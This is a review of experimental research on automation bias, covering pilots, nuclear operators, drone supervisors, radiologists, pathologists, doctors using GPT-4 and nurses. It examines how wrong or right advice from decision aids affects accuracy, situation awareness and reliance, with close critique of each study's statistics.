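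A careful pilot might shut down an engine even when the fire warning is probably false, because an aircraft with several engines can fly without one, whereas ignoring a real fire may destroy the aircraft. The shutdown is therefore not proof of poor judgement by itself. However, caution does not explain why some pilots remembered a fire indication that did not exist. These false memories suggest that the warning affected how some pilots perceived or recalled the other evidence. If so, they may give the second crew member a mistaken account of what the instruments showed.

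Nadine Sarter and Beth Schroeder (2001) compared two ways of presenting an aid's conclusion to pilots who ran into ice during simulated approaches. Ice on the wing and ice on the tail can both make an aircraft stall, but they require different responses, and the wrong one can make matters worse. One group of pilots had a status display that showed where the ice was, another had a command display that showed how to respond, and a third had no aid.

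Both displays helped when the information was accurate. When it was inaccurate, pilots with either display did worse than pilots with no aid, and the drop in performance was larger with the command display and in unfamiliar icing conditions. In the four-stage scheme, the status display automates analysis and the command display automates the selection of an action, so the result supports the idea that errors at the later stage do more harm, at least when people have little time. A likely reason is that a command alone gives the pilot no diagnosis to check. A pilot who reads "ice on the tail" still has to work out a response, and may notice that the aircraft is not behaving as it should with ice there.

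Mary Cummings found a similar pattern in research on the Tomahawk cruise missile, in which operators had to redirect missiles already in flight to urgent new targets. One interface only narrowed down the available missiles, while another also recommended one. Operators who received a recommendation made less accurate choices when it was wrong.

The US Navy had already tried a different approach in its Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS) programme, which it began after the cruiser USS Vincennes mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking aircraft and shot it down in 1988. The researchers concluded that experienced officers spend most of their effort working out what an approaching aircraft is and what its crew intends. Once they have decided, they usually recognise what to do, as Klein's model of recognition-primed decision predicts. The researchers therefore built a display that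 set out the evidence for and against each interpretation of an aircraft's behaviour and left the choice of action to the officers.

This design addresses a weakness that the flight-planning experiment exposed. Nothing reminded pilots who saw the eastern route that it depended on the forecast, whereas a list of evidence against an interpretation shows the officer reasons to doubt it. But the officer still has to read the evidence and think of a response. This takes little effort for an officer who has seen many similar encounters, but more for a novice, and more in a problem like Case 2, where the pilots' main difficulty was finding the best of many possible routes.

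### What a staged failure can show

Simulators let researchers give the same difficult problem to many skilled people and make an aid fail at a chosen moment without endangering anyone. They also let researchers know whether the aid was right. This is most certain in the false-warning study, because the experimenters decided that there was no fire. In Case 3, the researchers judged the eastern route to be poor, but this was not tested, because nobody flew it and the storms never closed in.

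Decision aids fail much more often in experiments than in real use. One of the four automatic suggestions in the flight-planning experiment was poor, while a pilot who uses such a program at work might see hundreds of good routes before a bad one. If Parasuraman and Manzey are right that a long run of good advice makes people check less, pilots would accept the bad route more often at work than they did in the experiment. Real danger has the opposite effect, because a pilot with passengers on board has stronger reasons to ask what happens if the gap closes. The pilot can also discuss the plan with a co-pilot and a dispatcher, although the second crew member did not help much in the false-warning study. The experiments don't show which of these influences is stronger.

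For that reason, the comparisons between designs probably carry over to real cockpits better than the error rates do. But the flight-planning experiment had no fully unaided baseline, because the sketching pilots also had a computer to work out fuel and altitudes. It is also unknown how many of the four pilots who accepted the automatic suggestion in Case 3 would have gone west without it.

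## Simulator experiments on loss of situation awareness

Layton and colleagues recorded which displays each pilot opened, so they could tell which pilots had ignored the winds. Such a record doesn't show what a person understood from the displays they did open. Researchers need other measures to find out whether an aid leaves people less aware of the situation, and all of those measures can mislead.

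### Ways of measuring awareness

The best-known method for measuring situation awareness is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), which the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley introduced in 1988. The experimenter freezes the simulation without warning, blanks the displays and asks the participant about the situation at that moment. A pilot might have to say where the nearest storm cell is, whether it threatens the planned route and whether a gap between cells will still be open in twenty minutes. The experimenter compares the answers with the simulator's records.

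Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan, in *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*, mention worries that the freeze in this method may disrupt the task and that people who expect questions may behave differently. SAGAT also relies on memory, so an operator who cannot recall a pressure reading, but knows where to find it and when it matters, gets a low score.

Asking questions while the task continues avoids freezing the simulation, but busy people may answer late, badly or not at all, so a low score can reflect workload instead of poor awareness. In *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies* (Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan, 2005), people supervising simulated aircraft received twelve questions per session through a chat window, such as how many attacks were due to start in the next five minutes. The researchers discarded the scores,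 which disagreed with an observer's ratings of the same people. People can also rate their own awareness, but someone who has overlooked a problem has no reason to give a low rating.

Experimenters can also make the automation fail and measure how fast and how well people take over, without asking them anything. Slides from SA Technologies, Endsley's company, divide the difficulty into detecting the failure and then understanding the system's state. A slow takeover may mean that the person had trouble with either, or that they are out of practice with the controls. The pilots who chose the faster route without checking the winds showed that good performance doesn't prove awareness either. Cummings and colleagues consider performance a suitable measure only when awareness determines how well people do.

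### When the expert system stops

Endsley and Kiris (1995) automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that reasons from stored specialist knowledge. They measured participants' awareness with questions and also had the system fail. Low awareness was associated with slower decisions after the failure, and the loss of awareness depended on how much control the person had kept. Endsley and Kiris think the most likely cause was a shift from active to passive processing. A person approving a route can read the facts without working out how they bear on each other, which a person choosing a route has to do.

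Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) report in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* that the slowdown in that experiment was largest with a "consensual" version of the expert system, which resembled an aid that carries out its own plan once the person agrees. They wanted to learn whether leaving more of the work to people prevents such losses.

### Three aids for a life-support system

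In their first experiment, 56 engineering students supervised a simulated life-support system in a space capsule. The system normally kept oxygen, cabin pressure and other conditions within range automatically, but valves and sensors sometimes failed. When an alarm came on, the student had to identify the fault, order the right repair and control the affected part by hand for the 60 seconds the repair took. Meanwhile, the student had to record the carbon dioxide level every minute and click an icon whenever it appeared.

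One group had no aid. A second received a diagnosis of each fault, and a third received a diagnosis and a list of actions to take. The fourth group's aid also carried out those actions once the student approved. Every student could check a diagnosis by clicking on gauges and graphs, which each stayed visible for ten seconds. Most faults took two to four readings to confirm, and the hardest also required the student to adjust the system and watch what happened. The researchers told the students that the aid was highly but not perfectly reliable and that they should check it.

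After half a day of training, the students worked through five 40-minute blocks with six faults in each. They all worked unaided in the first and last blocks. In the middle three blocks, the aids diagnosed every fault correctly until the end of the fourth block, when they misdiagnosed an extra fault.

| | Diagnosis only | Diagnosis and list of actions | Aid acts once approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to identify a fault, with a working aid | 28.3 seconds | 28.5 seconds | 20.9 seconds |
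| Time oxygen was out of range, with a working aid | 142.5 seconds | 137.6 seconds | 103.1 seconds |
| Students who followed the wrong diagnosis | 6 of 14 | 7 of 14 | 5 of 14 |
| Control of oxygen in the last block, compared with the first | Better | Better | Slightly worse |

While the aids were working, aided students identified almost every fault correctly on the first attempt, compared with 91% for the unaided group. The most automated aid reduced workload the most and also made students faster at identifying faults, although all three aids gave the same diagnosis. Students with that aid apparently accepted the diagnosis sooner. For the hardest faults, they tended to look at the gauges but skip the adjustments needed to be sure of the diagnosis.

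When the aid gave the wrong diagnosis, 18 of the 42 aided students followed it, while 13 of the 14 unaided students identified the same fault correctly. The error rate did not differ significantly between the aids, but with only 14 students in each group, the experiment could have missed a fairly large difference.

The loss in the final block was narrower than Endsley and Kiris's work might suggest. Students diagnosed faults as well as before, or faster, whichever aid they had used. Only those whose aid had carried out the repairs failed to improve at controlling the oxygen by hand. Since they could still diagnose faults, lack of practice explains this better than lack of awareness does.

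### Looking without taking it in

Of the 18 students who followed the wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened every reading needed to show that it was wrong. They spent no longer on each reading than they had when the aid was right, whereas students who caught the error slowed down. Manzey and colleagues suspected that the 11 had looked at the readings without taking them in.

They tested this in a second experiment with 88 engineering students, all using the most automated aid. As soon as a student accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis, the researchers stopped the simulation and asked what the aid had proposed, which readings the student had checked and how those readings related to each other. This is similar to a SAGAT freeze but focuses on one decision. Eleven students followed the wrong diagnosis. Six had not checked everything. Of the five who had, four could not correctly report what they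 had seen, and three of those remembered a normal nitrogen flow when it had been far too low. Only one student knew that the readings contradicted the aid and followed it anyway.

Among the 77 students who rejected the wrong diagnosis, only four had similar trouble remembering. The difference supports the idea that people can look at contradictory evidence without noticing it, but doesn't prove it. Students who had just accepted a diagnosis that implied normal nitrogen flow may have reconstructed their memories to fit, much as the pilots in the false-warning study remembered signs of a fire. Either way, a log of which readings someone opened is weak evidence that they checked the advice.

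The second experiment also varied whether students saw the aid give a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. At the end, 2 of the 44 who had seen this early failure followed a wrong diagnosis, compared with 9 of the 44 who had never seen the aid fail. The early failure also reduced trust, which recovered only after about 20 correct diagnoses. The students did not check the aid less carefully as their trust returned, so their stated trust would have been a poor measure of how carefully they were checking it.

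Parasuraman and Manzey's model predicts that a long run of good advice makes the first failure more dangerous. In this experiment, among students who had not previously seen the aid fail, 6 of 22 followed the wrong diagnosis after five correct ones and 3 of 22 did so after twenty. This is the opposite of what the model predicts, although the difference could easily be chance. Twenty correct diagnoses in one afternoon are also a poor test of the reliance people develop over months or years of using an aid at work.

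### Eighteen experiments together

In 2014 Linda Onnasch, Manzey and colleagues published a meta-analysis of 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. They ranked the versions in each experiment from least to most automated and used Kendall's tau to measure how closely this order matched the order of the results. Tau is 1 if results rise at every step towards more automation and −1 if they fall at every step. They treated results as different only if the difference was statistically significant.

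More automation tended to improve routine performance (average tau 0.51) but weaken situation awareness (−0.29) and performance after people had to resume the work by hand (−0.34). These declines appeared most likely when a system went from analysing information to selecting actions. This fits Sarter and Schroeder's icing experiment, in which inaccurate commands did more harm than inaccurate status reports.

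The life-support experiment fits less well. Students who received only a diagnosis followed wrong advice about as often as those who also received a list of actions. The loss of manual control appeared at the next stage of automation, when the aid carried out the actions. Manzey and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by Lorenz and others with almost the same task, in which people recovered better with the most automated aid. That aid acted by itself unless the person vetoed it within a fixed time, and people used the time to check the diagnosis.

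The result for awareness is the weakest of the three. It only just reached significance in a one-tailed test (p = 0.049), which looks only for an effect in the expected direction. Besides direct measures such as SAGAT, the meta-analysis counted omission and commission errors as signs of lost awareness, although these errors can have other causes.

Because the comparison includes unaided work, part of the apparent loss of awareness from more automation may come from having any aid at all. If unaided people do better than the users of three different aids, and the aids do not differ from each other, tau is −0.71, the same value as in the meta-analysis for awareness in the first life-support experiment. The distinction matters to a designer who has already decided to provide an aid and only has to choose between a diagnosis and a recommendation.

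Later authors have often been less cautious. In a research agenda for human-centred industry, Johnson (2025) cites the meta-analysis as evidence of "clear trade-offs" between routine performance and both awareness and recovery.

### Licensed operators in a nuclear control room

Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that the trade-off applies to complex workplaces. They point out that only four of the 18 experiments had participants who were not students. Of those four, only the icing experiment showed routine performance rising with automation. None of the four showed a loss of awareness, though the icing experiment contributed no awareness result.

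They also ran their own experiment, in which licensed nuclear power plant operators worked through complex scenarios in a full-scale control-room simulator with four levels of automated procedures. Neither performance nor workload showed a trend. Situation awareness rose with the level of automation, and the effect was large, accounting for about 30% of the variation not explained by other factors (a partial eta-squared of 0.30).

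This seriously challenges the claim that automation generally reduces awareness, but it is weaker evidence about recovery. Jamieson and Skraaning list no result from their own experiment for operators who had to resume work by hand. Of the four earlier experiments with non-students, only one, with air traffic controllers, supplied such a result, and it found no significant difference. A non-significant result from a study with few participants is weak evidence that there is no difference. Jamieson and Skraaning's table also leaves out the icing pilots' poor performance with inaccurate information, because the meta-analysis measured recovery by manual performance after the automation had failed completely.

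Expertise might partly explain why the nuclear operators kept track of events. They know the plant well enough to notice when a procedure no longer suits the situation, whereas the engineering students had only a few hours of training. Expertise can't be the whole explanation, though, because inaccurate advice misled the pilots in the icing study, who were also professionals.

A complex task may also give people something useful to do with the attention that automation frees. For example, an operator who no longer has to work through each step of a procedure can watch the rest of the plant. The review *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014) found that drivers with either kind of automation were less aware than manual drivers if they turned to tasks unrelated to driving. If awareness depends on how people use the freed attention, the same degree of automation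 could improve it in a control room and reduce it in a car.

"More automation" is also hard to define. Automating a procedure step by step differs from adding a recommendation to a diagnosis, even if both count as moving up one rank. Jamieson and Skraaning cite a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration which found that several airlines had tried to define fixed levels of automation for their pilots. The airlines gave up because pilots switch the autopilot, autothrottle and other functions on and off in many combinations that do not form a single scale. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, defends the trade-off model and argues that simplifying or elaborating it can meet some of the objections to its use in design. Better categories would help only if they predicted results in settings like the nuclear simulator, where the present ones failed to do so.

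### Four unmanned aircraft

Mitchell and colleagues' experiment with unmanned aircraft shows how much the details of an aid can matter. Twelve people, nine of them air force officers or reserve officer trainees, each supervised four simulated aircraft on a 30-minute mission to destroy air defences. Three people used each of four versions of the software. The simplest version listed the schedule in a table, and the next displayed it as a timeline. The third also highlighted periods on the timeline when the operator would be overloaded and recommended delaying particular attacks. In the most automated version, the computer armed and fired the weapons unless the operator vetoed the action during a 30-second warning, an arrangement known as management by exception.

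Each person completed a calm session with seven changes of plan and a busy one with thirteen. Management by exception scored best overall, but in the busy session it was significantly better only than the version with recommendations, which scored worst. Mitchell and colleagues think highlighting the problems led people to try to perfect the whole schedule and neglect what the aircraft needed at that moment. Each recommendation solved the conflict it addressed but could create another one later. Some operators watched the timeline so closely that they sent aircraft straight through marked threat areas. Performance therefore did not change steadily with automation, since the most automated version did best and the second most automated did worst.

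According to the report's summary, management by exception led to more mistaken strikes, which it describes as attacks on friendly targets. In the experiment, these were targets that commanders had removed from the list during the mission. People using management by exception hit more of them than people with either the plain timeline or the recommendations, but those working from the table hit the most. There were only eight mistaken strikes, seven of them in the busy session, and the differences between versions were far from statistically significant (p = 0.878). The experiment therefore gives little evidence that management by exception causes mistaken strikes, but eight events are too few to rule out a substantial risk.

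Mitchell and colleagues attribute the mistakes under management by exception to complacency. Yet these operators correctly stopped an attack 13 times. They used the veto button five times, and in the other eight cases they removed the target from the aircraft's plan, which took more steps. The researchers regard this as a sign that operators understood the situation and were not just reacting to the warning box.

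Management by exception also received the best ratings for understanding the current situation, though not for predicting what would happen next. Its ratings may be too high. The researchers had discarded the chat questions and relied on the observer's ratings, which depended partly on how long aircraft sat idle at a target because the operator had lost track of them. When the computer fires by itself, an aircraft seldom waits for an order to fire, so the rating can improve even if the operator understands the situation no better.

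The same difficulty affects the researchers' broader conclusion that there is a limit to how many aircraft one person can supervise, however autonomous the aircraft become. They inferred this after attributing 63% of all waiting time in the calm session and 72% in the busy one to lost awareness. But they attributed a delay to lost awareness whenever the operator was neither dealing with the delayed aircraft nor busy with another and about to turn to the delayed one. Some of those delays may have been deliberate, because overloaded operators sometimes gave up on one aircraft to save the others.

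Mitchell and colleagues suggest keeping the high level of automation for routine work in future systems and finding another way to support critical decisions. *Task Partitioning Effects in Semi-Automated Human–Machine System Performance* (2014) offers some support for keeping a person in control of the weapon. In its experiment, the computer found and identified targets, and pilots either controlled weapon release or left that to the computer too. Pilots responded faster on a monitoring task when they kept control of weapon release.

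## Experiments with doctors and nurses

Doctors and nurses have often spent years on the kinds of cases that researchers show them, while the students in the life-support simulator had half a day of training. Experiments with clinicians are therefore a better test of whether skilled people catch an aid's mistakes. Researchers can also usually establish the right answer, for instance from a biopsy or a panel of specialists with more information than the participants.

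In the usual design, clinicians judge a set of cases without an aid and then judge the same cases again with one. Some of the advice is wrong, either because the researchers planted errors or because they used a real program that makes mistakes. Comparing the two sets of answers shows how often clinicians abandoned a correct judgement after wrong advice and how often they corrected a mistake after right advice.

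Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, used this design with 259 Swedish doctors and medical students. Participants looked at 21 photographs of children's eardrums for 30 seconds each and decided whether the ear was normal, had fluid behind the eardrum or had an acute infection. They then saw the photographs again in a different order, with a probability for each diagnosis that supposedly came from an AI system. One of the researchers had made up the probabilities so that they favoured the right diagnosis for 18 photographs and a wrong one for three.

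Accuracy rose from 64% to 75% with the aid, still well below the 86% participants would have scored by always taking its top diagnosis. On the three photographs with wrong advice, accuracy fell from 41% to 25%. Participants had diagnosed those three correctly 322 times on their own, and they gave up the correct answer in 174 of those cases (54%). The paper's counts for the other 18 photographs imply an overall accuracy of 70% with the aid, not the reported 75%, so they are harder to use.

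### Wrong suggestions for mammograms

In the best-known experiment of this kind, by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023), 27 radiologists sorted 50 mammograms into categories on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested category, supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the product seem credible, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, Sánchez (2026) reviews the experiment alongside more recent work.

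The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the moderately experienced, the figures were 81.3% and 24.8%. Wrong suggestions affected the most experienced less, but their accuracy still fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

These drops probably overstate how much the wrong suggestions lowered the radiologists' scores. The higher figures are for mammograms with correct suggestions, and the radiologists might have scored lower than that with no suggestion. The aid was also simulated, and the readings did not affect any patients.

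Sánchez points out that 12 errors in 40 is far above the error rate of aids in clinical use, so the experiment cannot show how much harm to expect in routine screening. The 45.5% is not necessarily too pessimistic, because it describes only the cases with wrong advice, and radiologists might follow a rare error even more readily after a long run of good advice. A lower error rate would certainly change the average, however. If an aid were wrong in 2% of cases and the scores with correct and wrong advice stayed the same, the most experienced group would score 81.6% overall, only 0.7 points less than with an aid that never erred.

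A belief that computers are superior is unlikely to be the whole explanation. In another experiment that Sánchez describes, doctors did about equally badly with the same wrong advice whether the researchers said it came from an AI system or a human expert.

Aids that mark suspicious areas can also mislead readers when they mark nothing. Sánchez reports an eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For the cancers the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate was 71% without the aid and 39% with it. Such misses are omission errors, like those in Skitka's experiment. The readers' gaze patterns changed only when the prompts were wrong, which suggests the aid affected where they looked as well as what they concluded. The study was small, and the researchers deliberately included an unusually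 high number of AI errors.

### Pathologists under time pressure

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) studied judgements on a continuous scale, unlike mammogram ratings, which fall into a few categories. A continuous scale shows how far advice shifts an estimate as well as whether it changes the answer. Twenty-eight pathology experts, most with more than 15 years of experience, estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. This percentage matters because genetic tests need enough tumour DNA to work. The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the minimum for one such test.

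The experts first made their estimates alone. Two weeks later they made them again for the same images with the help of a real cell-detection program, which was highly accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest. In both rounds, half of the images came with a ten-second countdown.

The program made the experts' estimates more accurate on average. The typical error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 points with it. But in 67 of 560 decisions, the experts switched to the program's side of the 25% line, which corrected 29 wrong judgements and made 38 correct ones wrong. An aid can therefore improve estimates on average and still do harm near a threshold where the decision changes.

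Rosbach and colleagues divide the 38 spoiled judgements by all 560 decisions to get an automation bias rate of about 7%. Many of those decisions involved correct advice that could not have misled anyone, so the rate does not measure how often incorrect advice misled people. By the same calculation, the rate in the ear-infection study is only 3%, even though participants there gave up more than half of the correct answers that the aid contradicted. The program also may not have caused all 38 spoiled judgements. People who estimate the same image twice often give different numbers, and no group in this experiment repeated the task without the program.

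There were 19 spoiled judgements with the countdown and 19 without it. The final estimates in these cases were on average 27.8 points from the truth with the countdown and 19.4 points without it. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure made automation bias more severe but not more frequent. But with only 19 widely scattered errors in each group, the eight-point gap could easily be chance. There is better evidence that the experts relied more on the program when rushed. On a scale from 0 for ignoring the advice to 1 for adopting it completely, their average score rose from 0.48 to 0.54 (p = 0.017).

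To measure anchoring, the researchers modelled each final estimate as a weighted combination of the expert's first estimate and the program's estimate. The expert's estimate had a weight of 0.55 and the program's 0.44. Under time pressure, the weights were 0.50 and 0.48. An expert who first estimated 20% for an image and then saw a prediction of 40% would therefore end up near 30%, crossing the 25% line.

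It is doubtful that this is anchoring, because equal weights can be sensible, as Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge. An expert whose own estimates become less accurate under time pressure also has good reason to rely more on the program. The weights may be inflated too, because the program's figure and the expert's second estimate both depend on the true percentage, so the figure would help to predict the second estimate even if the expert had ignored it. The experts also moved towards the program's estimate whether that made their own better or worse, which is more troubling.

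### Good advice that doctors ignored

Doctors can also lose accuracy by sticking to their own opinion. Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, analysed how 22 endoscopists looked for cancers and their precursors in videos of Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet that can lead to cancer. The endoscopists judged the videos with and without a real AI system that highlighted suspicious areas.

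Roser and colleagues tabulate 1,034 pairs of decisions, in which the endoscopists were right 69% of the time alone and 74% with the aid. The aid by itself was right 85% of the time. When only the aid was right, the endoscopists adopted its answer in 86 of 240 cases (36%). When only the endoscopist was right, they gave up their answer in 20 of 70 cases (29%). These rates are close, so the endoscopists were not much better at recognising good advice than if they had followed it at random. They missed 154 correct diagnoses through under-reliance on the aid and 20 through over-reliance. In interviews, they often could not say why they had disregarded the aid, except that it "did not feel right".

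Dermatologists may be similarly hard to persuade. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Küper, Lodde and colleagues, 2025), 223 dermatologists classified images of skin lesions and relied little on the aid. The researchers measured acceptance of correct advice separately from resistance to wrong advice, because someone who ignores all advice scores perfectly on resistance.

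*Under what influence* (Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, 2026) is the largest analysis in this section, covering 330 clinicians and more than 15,000 decisions in four experiments on MRI scans, electrocardiograms, X-rays and endoscopy. Clinicians agreed with the aid up to 81% of the time, but agreement alone is a poor measure of influence. The aid had the most influence in the X-ray experiment. In the MRI experiment, the measure of "self-anchoring" reached 6.94, which roughly means that doctors kept a wrong answer seven times as often as they changed it to the aid's right one. A study of a single task therefore cannot establish how much doctors in general defer to aids.

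### Whether experience protects

Wrong advice misled experienced doctors less in the mammography experiment, and a smaller study of brain scans found a wider gap between experienced and inexperienced readers. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers rated scans on which an AI system had wrongly marked an aneurysm, a bulge in a blood vessel. Inexperienced readers called the scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI but in only 7 of 30 with it. The very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings either way. With so few readers at each level of experience, one person who was unusually easy or hard to sway could change the result considerably.

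The ear-infection study is much larger, but whether experience helped there depends on how one measures the harm. The table shows accuracy on the three photographs with wrong advice, and the last two columns are calculated from the first two.

| Clinical experience | Correct alone | Correct with wrong advice | Drop in points | Drop as a share of accuracy alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical students | 35% | 17% | 18 | 51% |
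| Up to 5 years | 40% | 24% | 16 | 40% |
| 6–10 years | 42% | 27% | 15 | 36% |
| 11 years or more | 56% | 36% | 20 | 36% |

The most experienced doctors were the most accurate when given wrong advice, but their accuracy also fell by the most percentage points, because they had more correct answers to lose. Hedman and colleagues conclude that less experienced people were more often misled, based on the ratio of correct answers people gave up to correct answers they kept. This ratio was 0.9 for the most experienced doctors and 1.2 for the least experienced. Both descriptions are accurate. Final accuracy matters most to a patient, but a hospital deciding whether to give the aid to its senior staff should also consider the drop in points.

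Doctors with good judgement would defer somewhat less to advice as they gained experience, because a doctor who is right more often has less reason to accept the same advice. In the pathology study, each step up in experience, for example from 5–10 years to 10–15 years, lowered reliance on the program by 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1. This effect alone does not show that the more experienced pathologists were any better at spotting the program's errors.

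Experience may make people too confident in their own judgement. In the study of Barrett's oesophagus, the four experts were significantly more likely than the 18 non-experts to abandon a correct first diagnosis even though the aid agreed with it (p = 0.042). Roser and colleagues suggest that algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take advice from a machine, might explain this. That explanation is odd because the experts were also abandoning their own diagnosis.

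The finding is also very fragile, because it rests on five such decisions by experts and six by non-experts. The p-value matches a comparison that counts only the answers people changed when the aid was right, where five of the experts' 21 changes were for the worse, compared with six of the non-experts' 76. A more natural comparison uses all the correct first diagnoses that the aid supported, of which experts dropped 2.7% and non-experts 1.3%. That difference could easily be chance. When their own first answer was wrong, experts also accepted correct advice less often than non-experts, in 28% of cases compared with 38%, but chance could explain that too. With the aid, both groups were right about 74% of the time.

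Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, gave 21 clinicians four real case records each and asked whether they would refer the child for an autism evaluation. For two of the records, the clinicians had software that underlined relevant behaviours and suggested a diagnosis. Trainees and fully trained clinicians reacted to this advice in opposite ways. Overall, the clinicians made the right decision slightly less often with the software (57%) than without it (67%), although the difference was not significant. With the software, they were right in 62.5% of the 32 cases with correct advice and 40.0% of the ten cases with wrong advice.

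Clinicians who had not finished their medical training were right in 11 of 16 decisions with correct advice and in none of four with wrong advice. Trained clinicians were right in 9 of 16 decisions with correct advice and in 4 of 6 with wrong advice. The difference between the groups was statistically significant, but the wrong advice concerned only two children. One child's record mistakenly still contained a sentence stating that the child had autism. The software suggested otherwise, and only two of the six clinicians who used it made the right decision. Three of the six who worked without it did, so the sentence was apparently easy to overlook with or without the software.

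### Doctors with language models

A radiologist can check a mark on a scan by looking at the spot. A large language model, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can suggest several diagnoses with reasons for each, and checking them may take a doctor almost as much thought as working out the diagnosis alone.

Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, ran a randomised trial in which 50 doctors worked through up to six written cases in an hour. All could use their normal reference sources, and one group could also use GPT-4, then a leading model. Expert raters, who did not know which group each doctor was in, scored the answers on the diagnoses considered, the evidence for and against each one, and the proposed next steps.

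Doctors' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The estimated benefit was 2 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −4 to 8, so the trial rules out a large improvement but not a modest one. GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92%. The doctors may have gained little from the model because they asked it poor questions, stuck to their first impressions or dismissed correct suggestions, but the trial did not test these explanations. The scoring may also have favoured the model, since it rewarded complete written reasoning, and language models readily produce long, orderly answers.

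A second trial from Goh's group had a better result. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* (2024), 92 doctors decided what to do next for the patients in five cases, and half of the doctors had access to GPT-4. According to the review *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* (2026), access to the model raised scores by 6.5 percentage points (confidence interval 2.7 to 10.2). The doctors with GPT-4 also spent about two minutes longer on each case, and the extra thought may explain some of the improvement. In the diagnostic trial, doctors with GPT-4 had spent slightly less time per case than the others. The review also lists differences in the tasks, the available information and the scoring as possible reasons why the two trials had different results.

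GPT-4 dates from 2023, and newer models are much more capable. A more accurate model can help doctors more, but only if they accept its correct advice more often. Some later experiments have therefore changed how doctors work with the model. For *From Tool to Teammate* (2025), researchers instructed GPT-4 to collaborate with the doctor on a diagnosis. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) used spoken consultations instead of written cases, and the AI made suggestions while the doctor was still questioning the patient. According to the paper, other recent work suggests larger benefits when doctors receive training in AI or use the model in a collaborative procedure, but its own experiment also produced signs of over-reliance.

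It is less clear who gains most from such models. In *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* (2026), 42 orthopaedic doctors diagnosed 40 cases before and after getting help from a language model. The benefit did not differ significantly between intermediate and senior doctors (p = 0.10), but the study was too small to show that they benefited equally.

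In a trial by Qazi and colleagues (2025), which Sánchez reviews, doctors exposed to errors in an AI model's suggestions reasoned less accurately than those who received unaltered suggestions, even though all 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course on AI. The researchers planted serious errors in the suggestions for three of the six cases given to one group. Doctors in both groups could choose whether to consult the model. The trial had no untrained doctors for comparison, so the course might have reduced the damage without preventing it.

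Sánchez suggests that language models have helped less than image-reading aids because their advice is harder to check. Image-reading aids have raised detection rates in large trials of breast screening and colonoscopy. This fits the theory that people check advice when checking is easy. But easy checking does not help much if the doctor looks at the right spot and sees nothing wrong. The endoscopists who watched videos of Barrett's oesophagus could also look at the highlighted area, and they still rejected most of the advice that would have corrected them.

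### Testing nurses with good and bad predictions

Most of these experiments classify advice as right or wrong, but many hospital aids produce a risk score, which can be slightly or badly misleading. *Empirically derived evaluation requirements for responsible deployments of AI in safety-critical settings* (Morey, Rayo and Woods, 2025) introduces Joint Activity Testing, a procedure for evaluating such aids. Researchers choose cases on which the aid performs well, moderately or badly, and measure how well people perform with and without it at each level.

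In *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025), researchers summarise their main experiment, in which 450 nursing students and a dozen licensed nurses reviewed ten real intensive care cases. Participants rated their concern about each patient from 1 to 10, and they did well if they rated emergencies high and other patients low. They worked without AI, with an AI-predicted probability that the patient would need emergency attention, with AI annotations on the patient's data, or with both the prediction and the annotations.

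Participants did 53% to 67% better than without AI when its predictions were most accurate, and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading. If performance was measured as the gap between the ratings for emergencies and for other patients, a loss of 100% means the ratings no longer distinguished the two groups, and a larger loss means participants were more worried about the other patients than about the emergencies. Annotations alone had a similar but weaker effect.

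The algorithm did badly on some cases that nurses found easy without it. Its misleading predictions led participants to misjudge those cases, although in theory they could have corrected the algorithm's errors. Follow-up analyses suggested that they could not reliably tell good predictions from bad ones.

The researchers say that years of experience do not reliably predict who will recover from an aid's mistakes, but this experiment included only a dozen licensed nurses and adds little evidence for that. Ten cases are also too few to show how often an aid would mislead nurses on a real ward, and the average effect depends on that frequency. If the best predictions improve performance by 60%, the most misleading ones reduce it by 108%, and every case is one or the other, gains and losses balance when 36% of cases are misleading. An aid that misled nurses in one case in twenty would look very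 good on average, although in those cases the nurses could no longer tell which patients were in danger.

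## What studies of trust add

The clinicians in these experiments accepted some advice that misled them and rejected some that would have helped. A common explanation is that they trusted the aid too much in the first case and too little in the second. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, define trust as an attitude, a person's expectation that someone or something will help them reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. They distinguish this attitude from reliance, which is how the person then acts.

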